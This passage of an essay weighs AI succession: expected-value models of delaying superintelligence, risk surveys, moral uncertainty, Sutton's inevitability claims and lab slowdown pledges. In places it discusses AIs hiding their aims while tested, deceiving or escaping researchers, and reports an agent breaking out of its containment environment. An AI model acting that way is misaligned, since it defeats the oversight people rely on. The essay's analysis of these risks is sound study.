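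Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true. Physicists can settle disagreements with experiments, but moral philosophers mostly have to test theories against their sense of what is right in particular cases. An AI gets this sense from its training. If the training gave it bad intuitions, thinking harder might make its moral views more consistent without correcting them.

Premise 3 may be the hardest to defend. People often seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Some philosophers, called internalists, reply that nobody who sincerely judges an act to be wrong can be wholly unmoved by that judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an AI would make sincere moral judgements. The crystal-maker could predict exactly which acts a perfect moral judge would condemn and use the prediction only to avoid getting caught. To rule this out, one has to show that a mind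 that ignored morality would be making a mistake in reasoning. Kant thought it would be, but many philosophers disagree.

Even if all the premises are true, humans with good AI advisers could find the moral truth too, so moral realism alone doesn't imply that we should give up control. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should give it up anyway, because most people wouldn't act on what they learned. He suspects that most of us wouldn't much care if a superintelligence told us that the suffering of wild animals was hugely important. So he wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality and act on their conclusions. He thinks these AIs should pursue objective values if there are any, and otherwise seek a compromise between the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of us would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and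 20% a critical-level theory, the AIs would act as if those groups held seats in a parliament.

Under this proposal, humans would not go extinct and might keep the whole solar system. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to build AIs that care about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, rather than rely on intelligence alone to produce good aims. He warns that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad. So he and Soares agree that someone has to build concern for morality into the AI.

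Cooperation might also produce convergence. Nick Bostrom has suggested that advanced civilisations and superintelligences elsewhere might form a "cosmic host" whose norms a new superintelligence would have reason to respect. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) asks whether such norms would be neutral about what a mind is made of. They might be, since it would be hard to bargain with silicon minds while treating them as inferior. But the need to bargain gives you a reason to respect those who can help or harm you, and humans might not be able to do either.

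Even if morality does depend on our attitudes, we can object to what AIs prefer. *Alignment and succession* argues that people who refuse to say what determines value, and tell everyone to fulfil their own desires, end up with succession anyway, because AI researchers fulfil their desire to build powerful AI and the AI then fulfils its desire to take over the universe. This is a good objection to the view that all desires are equally valid, but that is itself a moral view, and an anti-realist can reject it. She can hate cruelty and try to prevent it, including cruelty by AIs, while believing that her hatred comes from her and not from the structure of the universe.

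### Checking before handing over

Faggella wants a powerful AI to inherit the Earth only if it is a "worthy successor." He asks above all that it be conscious and *autopoietic*. The word literally means self-creating, and he uses it for a mind that keeps expanding its powers and bringing new kinds of value into the world.

The first criterion is the condition of consciousness. The second doesn't guarantee either of the other conditions. The crystal-maker could invent new physics every year and grow more capable without end, as long as this helped it make crystals. Requiring "new kinds of value" would exclude the crystal-maker only if we already knew which new things were valuable. Astral Codex Ten has a longer list, which includes distinct individuals, art, philosophy and curiosity. According to the post, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would study physics, because physics is useful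 for making them. Music might be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimisation for some goal could remove it.

It would be hard to verify that an AI successor was conscious. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed questioning a machine about ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, on the theory that a being with an inner life will grasp them easily. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass such a test. These models are trained on thousands of ghost stories, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of an inner life. Testers could keep everything about minds and souls out of a system's training, but that system would differ from the ones companies build.

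AIs' reports of their own happiness aren't much better evidence, since training affects those too. Caviola and Saad's participants expected only a minority of unconscious systems to claim systematically that they had experiences, and only a minority of conscious ones to deny it. But if there were billions of systems, even a small minority could produce many millions of mistaken reports.

To check an AI's aims, Bentham's Bulldog would look for strong evidence that it isn't secretly scheming, either from how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave or from research that uncovers its motives by examining its internal workings. He would also want it to have stable preferences, to be open to changing its values for good reasons, and to have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. These requirements are sensible, but an AI that wanted power would also have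 good reason to run the company well, so a good record is weak evidence of good aims unless we can also tell why the AI made those decisions.

It is even less clear how we could test for moral wisdom. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Once we are confident of an AI's philosophical ability, he says, we can ask it whether its values are objectively right. This is less reassuring than it would be in mathematics, where people can check a proof they could never have found. In ethics, two people can follow every step of an argument for an appalling conclusion, and one will accept the conclusion while the other rejects a premise. We also have no agreed answers to check the AI against on the questions where we most need help.

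Faggella hopes for a mind with better things to care about than we do, but the further an AI's aims rose above ours, the less we could tell by examining them whether they were wonderful or merely strange. An autopoietic mind would also keep changing itself, so even a perfect inspection would cover only the mind as it was at the time.

We could learn a good deal about AIs by giving them power gradually, as a firm tries out a new manager. But the manager knows the firm can still dismiss them. A successionist eventually wants a transfer of power that nobody can reverse, and no earlier trial could show how an AI would behave once it knew its power could not be taken back.

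## How should the risk be weighed under such uncertainty?

Imagine someone, Nadia, who doesn't mind whether the future belongs to human beings or to AIs with equally good lives. A laboratory is about to hand the world to a new system whose aims nobody can fully check. Nadia has no loyalty to our species that would lead her to object, but she does want the future to be good, and it won't be if the system feels nothing or cares only about crystals. Whether she should ask the laboratory to wait depends on three quantities:

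- *p* is the chance of a good outcome if we build now. For Nadia, that means flourishing humans, flourishing AIs or both.
- *p′* is the chance of a good outcome if we build after *n* more years of work on making AI safe and its aims good.
- *r* is the chance in any one year that something else makes humanity extinct.

To benefit from waiting, humanity has to survive the *n* years, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)^*n*, and then succeed, which has a probability of *p′*. So waiting is better when

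*p′*(1 − *r*)^*n* > *p*.

Suppose that *p* is 60%, that twenty years of work would raise it to 80%, and that *r* is 0.1% a year. Humanity then has a 98% chance of surviving the twenty years, so waiting gives about a 78% chance of a good outcome, against 60% for building now. Building now would be as good only if *r* were about 1.4% a year. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but when *r* is as low as 0.1%, waiting is better even if the work raises the chance of success only from 60% to 62%.

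The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides some evidence about *r*. It reports a panel of AI experts' forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert expected a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. That leaves roughly 5% for all other causes, or 0.07% a year, and many of those catastrophes would leave survivors. A rate of 1.4% a year would mean about a 65% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI, far more than these experts seem to expect.

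Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows that we should wait to launch as long as each year's proportional gain in the chance of success is greater than that year's risk from other causes, *r*. If the danger of launching falls by a tenth every year and *r* is 0.1%, we should launch once the danger has fallen to about 1%. Starting from Nadia's 40%, that would take around 35 years, and her overall chance of a good outcome would be about 96%.

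Binder points out that a government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. On the same assumptions, a government that faced a 1% yearly risk of destruction would serve its own interests best by launching once the danger fell to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the danger from 15% to 8% could then backfire, because the government would launch even though humanity would have done better to wait until the danger fell to 1%.

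### If human survival matters for its own sake

Nadia's formula gives no reason to delay a *peaceful replacement* by successors who are certain to flourish, because *p* is then 1 and waiting can't improve on it. Someone who thinks that human survival has special value needs another term. Let a good outcome be worth 1, and let it be worth an extra *v* if human beings survive as well. Let *h* be the chance of a good outcome that includes human survival if we build now, and *h′* the same chance after *n* years. Waiting is better when

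(1 − *r*)^*n* (*p′* + *h′v*) > *p* + *hv*.

For Nadia *v* is zero, so her formula is unchanged. Omar thinks human survival would make a good future a tenth better, so his *v* is 0.1. Suppose a laboratory offers a peaceful replacement with successors who are certain to have good lives, and nobody yet knows how to arrange *coexistence*, in which humans and AIs both flourish. Accepting the offer is worth 1. Suppose also that twenty more years of work would give an even chance of achieving coexistence, and that the good successors would still be available if it failed. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.03, so Omar should decline for now, even though he has no doubts about the successors.

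This argument works only if his attachment to humanity is fairly strong. If he thought human survival would make the future only 1% better, the 2% risk of losing everything during the wait would outweigh that gain. The argument for caution about good successors therefore depends on how much human survival is worth, whereas one can argue for caution about bad successors without assuming that humanity has special value.

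### What the experts' numbers can tell us

Surveys ask experts for the chance that AI will be catastrophic for humanity, which is close to *p* but not the same. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put several versions of that question to 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They also report a smaller study from 2022 that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of the 2023 questions for an audience at Harvard.

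| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers, 2023** | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| **AI experts, 2022** | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| **AI experts, 2026** | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
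| **Harvard audience** | AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, so its answer is weak evidence of what experts think. The other figures cover different events and periods. Most people would survive a catastrophe that killed 10% of us, and a disempowered humanity might survive indefinitely.

The researchers also disagree more than the medians suggest. On the 2023 question that the Harvard study adapted, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. An outsider who can't tell which researchers are right, and so gives each equal weight, should use the mean.

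Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Averaging their estimates would give about 50%, a figure that neither man's argument supports.

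Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But when asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they gave a date of 2116. Answers that shift by 69 years with the wording can't be very firm. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation that ran the survey, replies that four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10%. That makes it less likely that the wording produced the result, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. This objection is about how much attention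 the risk gets, and the risk could be 5% even if the critics are right.

Forecasts of extinction are somewhat more credible when they come from people who have predicted nearer developments well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. They evidently understand how fast AI is improving, but nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligent systems do.

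The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks extinction is the default outcome if we build superintelligence soon. When a reader asked him for a calculation, he said he could easily improvise one but wouldn't, because with so much uncertainty it would only add false precision to his argument. The same objection applies to Nadia's 0.6. The formula is still useful because it shows which facts would change her mind, and she can use it without trusting any particular value of *p*.

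She couldn't get *p* from the surveys anyway. If AIs took power from us and lived wonderfully, most respondents would presumably count that as severe disempowerment, whereas Nadia would count it as a success. If AI left us alone and filled the galaxy with miserable digital workers, she would call it a failure even though no human catastrophe had occurred. Her *p* could therefore be higher or lower than the surveys suggest, and it depends on how likely successors are to be conscious, happy and decent.

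### Keeping the choice open

Keeping humanity going has option value, which is the value of leaving a choice open until we know more. We can still let AIs replace humanity later if we decide they should, but if humanity dies out and the decision turns out to be a mistake, it may be impossible to correct.

Uncertainty can make waiting the best policy even for someone who expects replacement to be an improvement. Suppose a future with humans in charge is worth 100. A future with AI successors in charge has a 90% chance of being worth 120 and a 10% chance of being worth nothing, because the successors might not be conscious. Replacing humanity now is worth 108 on average, so a committed successionist might go ahead. But suppose twenty years of research would reveal whether the successors were conscious. We could then replace humanity if they were and keep humans in charge if they weren't, so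 waiting would be worth 118 on average. Even after subtracting 2% for the risk of extinction in the meantime, it is worth about 116.

All of that gain comes from what we would learn. If we learned nothing, waiting would leave us with the same gamble and a 2% loss, or about 106. Option value is therefore a poor argument for delay on questions we can never answer. If consciousness is one of them, Nadia has to decide how much uncertainty she can accept, because more time won't reduce it.

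Extinction might not be quite irreversible. Successors could keep our genomes and bring up new human beings centuries later. But we would be relying on them to want to, and if they turned out badly they probably wouldn't. The new humans also wouldn't be the people who had died. A *peaceful replacement* would stay reversible for much longer than a *forced replacement*, since a dwindling population could change its mind and have more children, provided it had enough land and independence to do so.

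Delay can close options as well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, and that a system strict enough to enforce one worldwide could become totalitarian. Someone who wants to preserve the choice about AI successors has to guard against these outcomes too, though a ban that later generations could repeal is easier to undo than human extinction.

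To take advantage of new information, we need a plan that depends on it. In Bostrom's model of such a plan, when a dangerous system first exists, nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and all seven are equally likely. Researchers test the system as they make it safer, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. A system with an 80% risk, for example, has an 80% chance of failing. The best policy is to set no fixed launch date, but to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails.

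Before the first test, the average risk in this model is 50%. A single pass reduces it to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. This reduction depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. But an AI that knew it was being tested could behave well until after the launch. If every dangerous system did that, the risk after a pass would still be 50%.

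There are signs that this problem has begun. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, that today's systems are starting to show situational awareness, which is an understanding of what they are and what circumstances they are in. A misaligned superintelligence could use that understanding to hide its aims or abilities. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence from today's systems than it would be from a machine that couldn't recognise a test, though it doesn't follow that they are hiding bad aims. This also affects Nadia's choice of what to do with the twenty years, because tests that an AI can recognise as tests would raise her confidence without raising *p′*.

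### The case for hurrying

So far we have counted no loss from the delay itself. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large that loss might be on the total view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars. If we used each star's energy to run computers that simulated human minds, then every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If the people were all biological, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second. On these figures, anyone who made settlement happen a second sooner would seem to do more good than nearly any charity in history.

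But Bostrom concluded that believers in the total view should care about safety much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing it all. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction in existential risk worth more than ten million years of delay. Nadia gains eighteen points by waiting twenty years, and that gain would outweigh even a delay of a hundred million years.

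Successionists who talk about spreading consciousness through the cosmos have less reason than anyone to hurry. The more valuable that future would be, the less a twenty-year delay matters compared with even a small improvement in the odds of achieving it.

According to the same paper, people who hold a person-affecting view do have a reason to hurry. On that view, it matters whether existing people live to enjoy the benefits, not just whether somebody eventually settles the galaxies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops this thought. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence on our side could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die, whereas critics of building it have compared it to Russian roulette.

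His simplest model gives a person alive today 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching now carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. That isn't a recommendation to accept a 97% risk, since the choice is only between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is often months or a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it at a middling pace. If the work goes very fast, we needn't wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is usually pointless.

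With Nadia's numbers, the choice between launching now and waiting depends heavily on one's view of value. In Bostrom's basic model, launching now with a 40% risk of killing everyone gives people alive today an average of 840 more years each. Waiting twenty years to halve the risk gives them about 695. On the same facts, the person-affecting view therefore opposes the delay, while the total view favours it.

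That result depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so 39% of the people now alive would die during the twenty-year wait. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. That rate will rise as people age, but even if a fifth of the people now alive died during the wait, waiting would give an average of more than 900 years of life, more than launching now would. For moderate risks like Nadia's, even a person-affecting view may therefore favour a considerable delay.

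The average also covers people whose interests conflict. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds, while an 85-year-old woman may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. Many people also value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, and few would toss a coin for either double their remaining life or instant death. Bostrom finds that this sort of preference makes longer delays worthwhile.

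Haggstrom objects that the model leaves out most of what people care about, including whether there will be future generations. He expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. A reader told him that he would certainly accept 1% and would seriously consider 20%. Neither had survey evidence. Haggstrom's better argument doesn't need any. He says that nobody should take such a gamble on behalf of the world without the consent of a solid majority of its people. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but even a surgeon who is right about the odds needs the patient's permission.

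In any case, the surgery argument does not help successionists. It is the best reason for hurrying, but it supports only building AI that keeps humans alive. People alive today gain their 1,400 years only if superintelligence stays on our side and looks after us, which is a form of coexistence. A system that replaced us would do nothing for the woman of 85, even if it flourished.

Superintelligence might also protect us from other dangers, such as engineered plagues and nuclear war. In Nadia's formula those dangers are part of *r*, and if *r* were above 1.4% a year she should launch now. Haggstrom's reader thought there was a very high risk that humanity wouldn't last another thousand years without superintelligence. He may be right, but the risk over the next twenty years could still be small. A danger of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of extinction over a thousand years but only 2%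 over twenty. Such a danger would give us a strong reason to build superintelligence eventually, but only a weak reason to build it before we know how to do it safely.

However, advanced AI short of superintelligence could raise *r* by helping people make biological weapons or by setting off a war between powers racing for the lead. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. A pause then would leave us with dangerous tools but without the protection a superintelligence could give.

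The most practical objection is that delay may not raise *p′*. If it is still 0.6 after twenty years, waiting has only reduced Nadia's chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.588. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could make things worse. Careful developers might stop while reckless ones continued in secret. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Or computers could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended and people had no time to adapt. In such cases *p′* would be lower than *p*, and waiting would be worse than building now even if nothing else threatened us.

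He therefore thinks the best time to pause is late, when the system exists but hasn't yet gone into general use. Researchers could then study the actual system, and even use it to help with the safety work. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The advice makes sense if developers can stop at that point. But a system clever enough to be worth studying may also be clever enough to deceive the people studying it, or to escape from them, and a company that has spent a fortune building it will find it hard to delay its release. Twenty years of work on weaker systems might raise *p′* less per year, but it would be safer.

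Proposals to pace AI development have to overcome these difficulties, and advocates of delay ought to say what the extra time is for. Nadia's formula supports waiting until we can tell what an AI wants, even when it knows we are looking, but it doesn't support waiting without a stated purpose.

### When you don't know which view is right

Nadia is sure of her values, but most people who think about extinction for long are unsure of theirs. Someone might find the total view fairly plausible, be drawn to the person-affecting view, and also suspect that humanity has irreplaceable value. Such a person needs a way to act under moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct.

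A decision-maker who follows only the view she finds most plausible may act on a theory she thinks is probably false. Suppose she gives 40% of her confidence to the total view and 30% to each of two others. If the total view implied that human extinction was worth a tiny increase in total well-being, she would accept that trade and ignore the 60% of her confidence in the other two.

Or she could multiply the value of each outcome on each view by her confidence in that view, and add up the results. This treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, but it requires a common unit of value. The view that humanity is irreplaceable doesn't imply any number of happy digital lives that would be worth as much as humanity's survival. And if she counts lives on a single scale, a total view with 10^58 of them at stake will outweigh everything else, even if she gives it only a one-in-a-billion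 chance of being right.

An imaginary parliament like the one Bentham's Bulldog proposed avoids some of this, if its seats reflect her confidence in each view and the delegates bargain. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be a "caucus in a 'moral parliament'". Critics replied that he had let one caucus decide for the whole parliament, and that assuming indifference to future people largely settles the answer before any calculation. Bostrom is right that working out what a single view implies can be useful, but his critics are right that nobody should take the result as advice unless they hold only that view.

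The delegates would want different things:

- *Total view*: to avoid losing the long future. They can wait, and they lose little if humans keep the Earth.
- *Person-affecting view*: help for people who are ill or dying now. They would like superintelligence soon, but only if it is likely to save those people.
- *Value tied to humanity*: human survival, whatever else fills the universe.
- *Suffering*: no new minds that might be miserable, however much happiness others enjoy.

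The last group would point out that Nadia's formula counts every failure as zero, though some futures would be worse than an empty universe. If half of the failures are as bad as a success is good, building now is worth 0.4 and waiting about 0.69, so the advantage of waiting grows from 0.18 to 0.29.

None of these delegates has a good reason to rush into replacing humanity, unless *r* is very high. The ones in a hurry want people to live longer, and medicine could extend lives without a superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most of us could then expect to live through a fifty-year wait, with no greater risk of death than we now face in ten years. If the other delegates agreed to fund that kind of research first, the person-affecting delegates could vote with them.

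The parliament's imagined delegates have no agreed rules for bargaining, so two people with the same doubts could imagine them reaching different deals. The parliament also can't help someone who has left out the right view. But it discourages people, including opponents of AI successors, from relying entirely on one theory. A person who gives even a tenth of her confidence to the total view has some reason to want minds beyond the Earth one day, and so to oppose a ban on them that no later generation could lift.

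## Is succession inevitable, and who could agree to it?

Nadia's choice between launching now and waiting assumes that somebody is able to wait. Many people who build AI doubt it, and if machines will take over whatever anyone decides, there may seem little point in asking whether they should. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), has stated this view unusually clearly. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he made four claims:

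1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four claims and the conclusion.

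The conclusion would hold even if the successors were people who had made themselves cleverer with AI, or if AI systems governed the world while humans lived on. Sutton himself said that the outcome could be good or bad. At a 2023 conference that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he proposed treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and imagined a form of coexistence in which they worked peacefully with people whose goals they didn't share.

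### What exactly would be inevitable?

People who call succession inevitable may mean that AI will keep improving, that AI will come to hold power, or that humans will die out. Someone can be almost sure of the first and still think the last unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that AI becomes superintelligent, an 80% chance that it then comes to hold power, and a 30% chance that humans die out if it does. The chance of extinction by this route is then about 23%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) similarly calls humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable" but says that belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling.

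Continued progress is the most likely of the three predictions to be right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. But they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sutton's argument gives no dates, and if succession will happen "eventually", people may still have centuries to decide how it happens.

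Intelligence doesn't always bring power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were better at physics than the politicians who then controlled it, but the politicians had armies, laws and money. Still, both groups were human, so the gap between them was small. Sutton's claim is much more plausible if the gap between AIs and people is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees, and if the AIs have goals that power would help them achieve.

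A large difference in intelligence doesn't settle whether the weaker party goes extinct. At the 2023 conference, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems too comforting, because people hunted New Zealand's moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a few centuries of arriving, and they didn't need to hate it to do so. But we also still share the planet with millions of less intelligent species.

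### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He gave two reasons in the interview. The first is that AI would be a triumph of people's effort, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. The second is that it would begin what he sees as the last of four great stages in the history of the universe: dust, stars, life and designed beings. He says we can already make new intelligent beings by having children, but we don't understand how their intelligence works. Designers would understand the beings they made, so they could improve them.

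Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it or hasten it. Everyone will die, but that isn't a reason to celebrate death or to bring it forward. If something terrible is certain, courage is still useful, but pride is out of place unless the result is good. Sutton recommends pride in understanding, which the builders of today's most capable systems say they lack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post called "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who shares Sutton's pride in designed intelligence therefore has a reason to wait until people understand intelligence well enough to design it.

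Sutton told Patel that we can regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as strangers and be horrified, and that this feels to him like a choice. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis however closely they were related to us. When Sutton said he is open to change because the world is in a pretty bad state, Patel answered that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel is right on both points. How we should feel about our successors depends on what they would be like, which Sutton's argument doesn't establish.

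Sutton also warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go our way, and would rather people worked towards local goals, such as those they have for their families. But wanting grandchildren is one such goal, and human extinction would prevent it. A company that builds humanity's replacement is also insisting on a particular future, much more forcefully than a couple who hope for grandchildren.

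Sutton's opposition to controlling AI fits awkwardly with his prediction that succession is inevitable. In a keynote reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he criticised calls to pause AI, to align it to people's goals and to limit its computing power. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", though he admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperating. If nobody could stop succession, there would be little need to argue against trying to stop it. Sutton could answer that a hopeless attempt can still do harm, as Prohibition did without ending drinking in America. That answer is fair, but it assumes the attempt is hopeless.

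### Could rivals slow down together?

Sutton is right that nobody governs the world and that people disagree about how to run it, but slowing one technology takes much less agreement. Governments that agreed about little else phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because those chemicals had substitutes and nobody expected them to give a country a military advantage.

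In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The employees say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

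Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' choice between racing and slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

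If an inspector now catches a racing laboratory with probability *d* and fines it 2 points, the average fine for racing is 2*d* points, so a laboratory does better by slowing down once *d* is above 50%. The laboratories need an inspector and a penalty, but they don't have to like each other or agree on how to run the world. They might need less enforcement if their leaders thought that winning the race could kill them too. If that fear lowered the value of racing alone to 2.5 points, each laboratory would slow down as long as it was confident that the other would.

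Some companies have slowed down without any such arrangement. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain it. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

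These steps are sincere enough to cost something, but they buy very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model implies that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The waiting periods do more, if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

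| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all office work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by these estimates his waiting period would provide about a third of a year.

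Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, regards a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of great benefits, and he believes careful builders can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate, and if China insists on racing, to resume as slowly as it can without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic stays near the front partly to spread good habits through the industry, and that this encourages the others to race too.

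A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a more sweeping statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They say they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant losing "humanity's control over its own future". Taken at its word, the statement rejects all AI succession, even if AI would rule well and everyone would live. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

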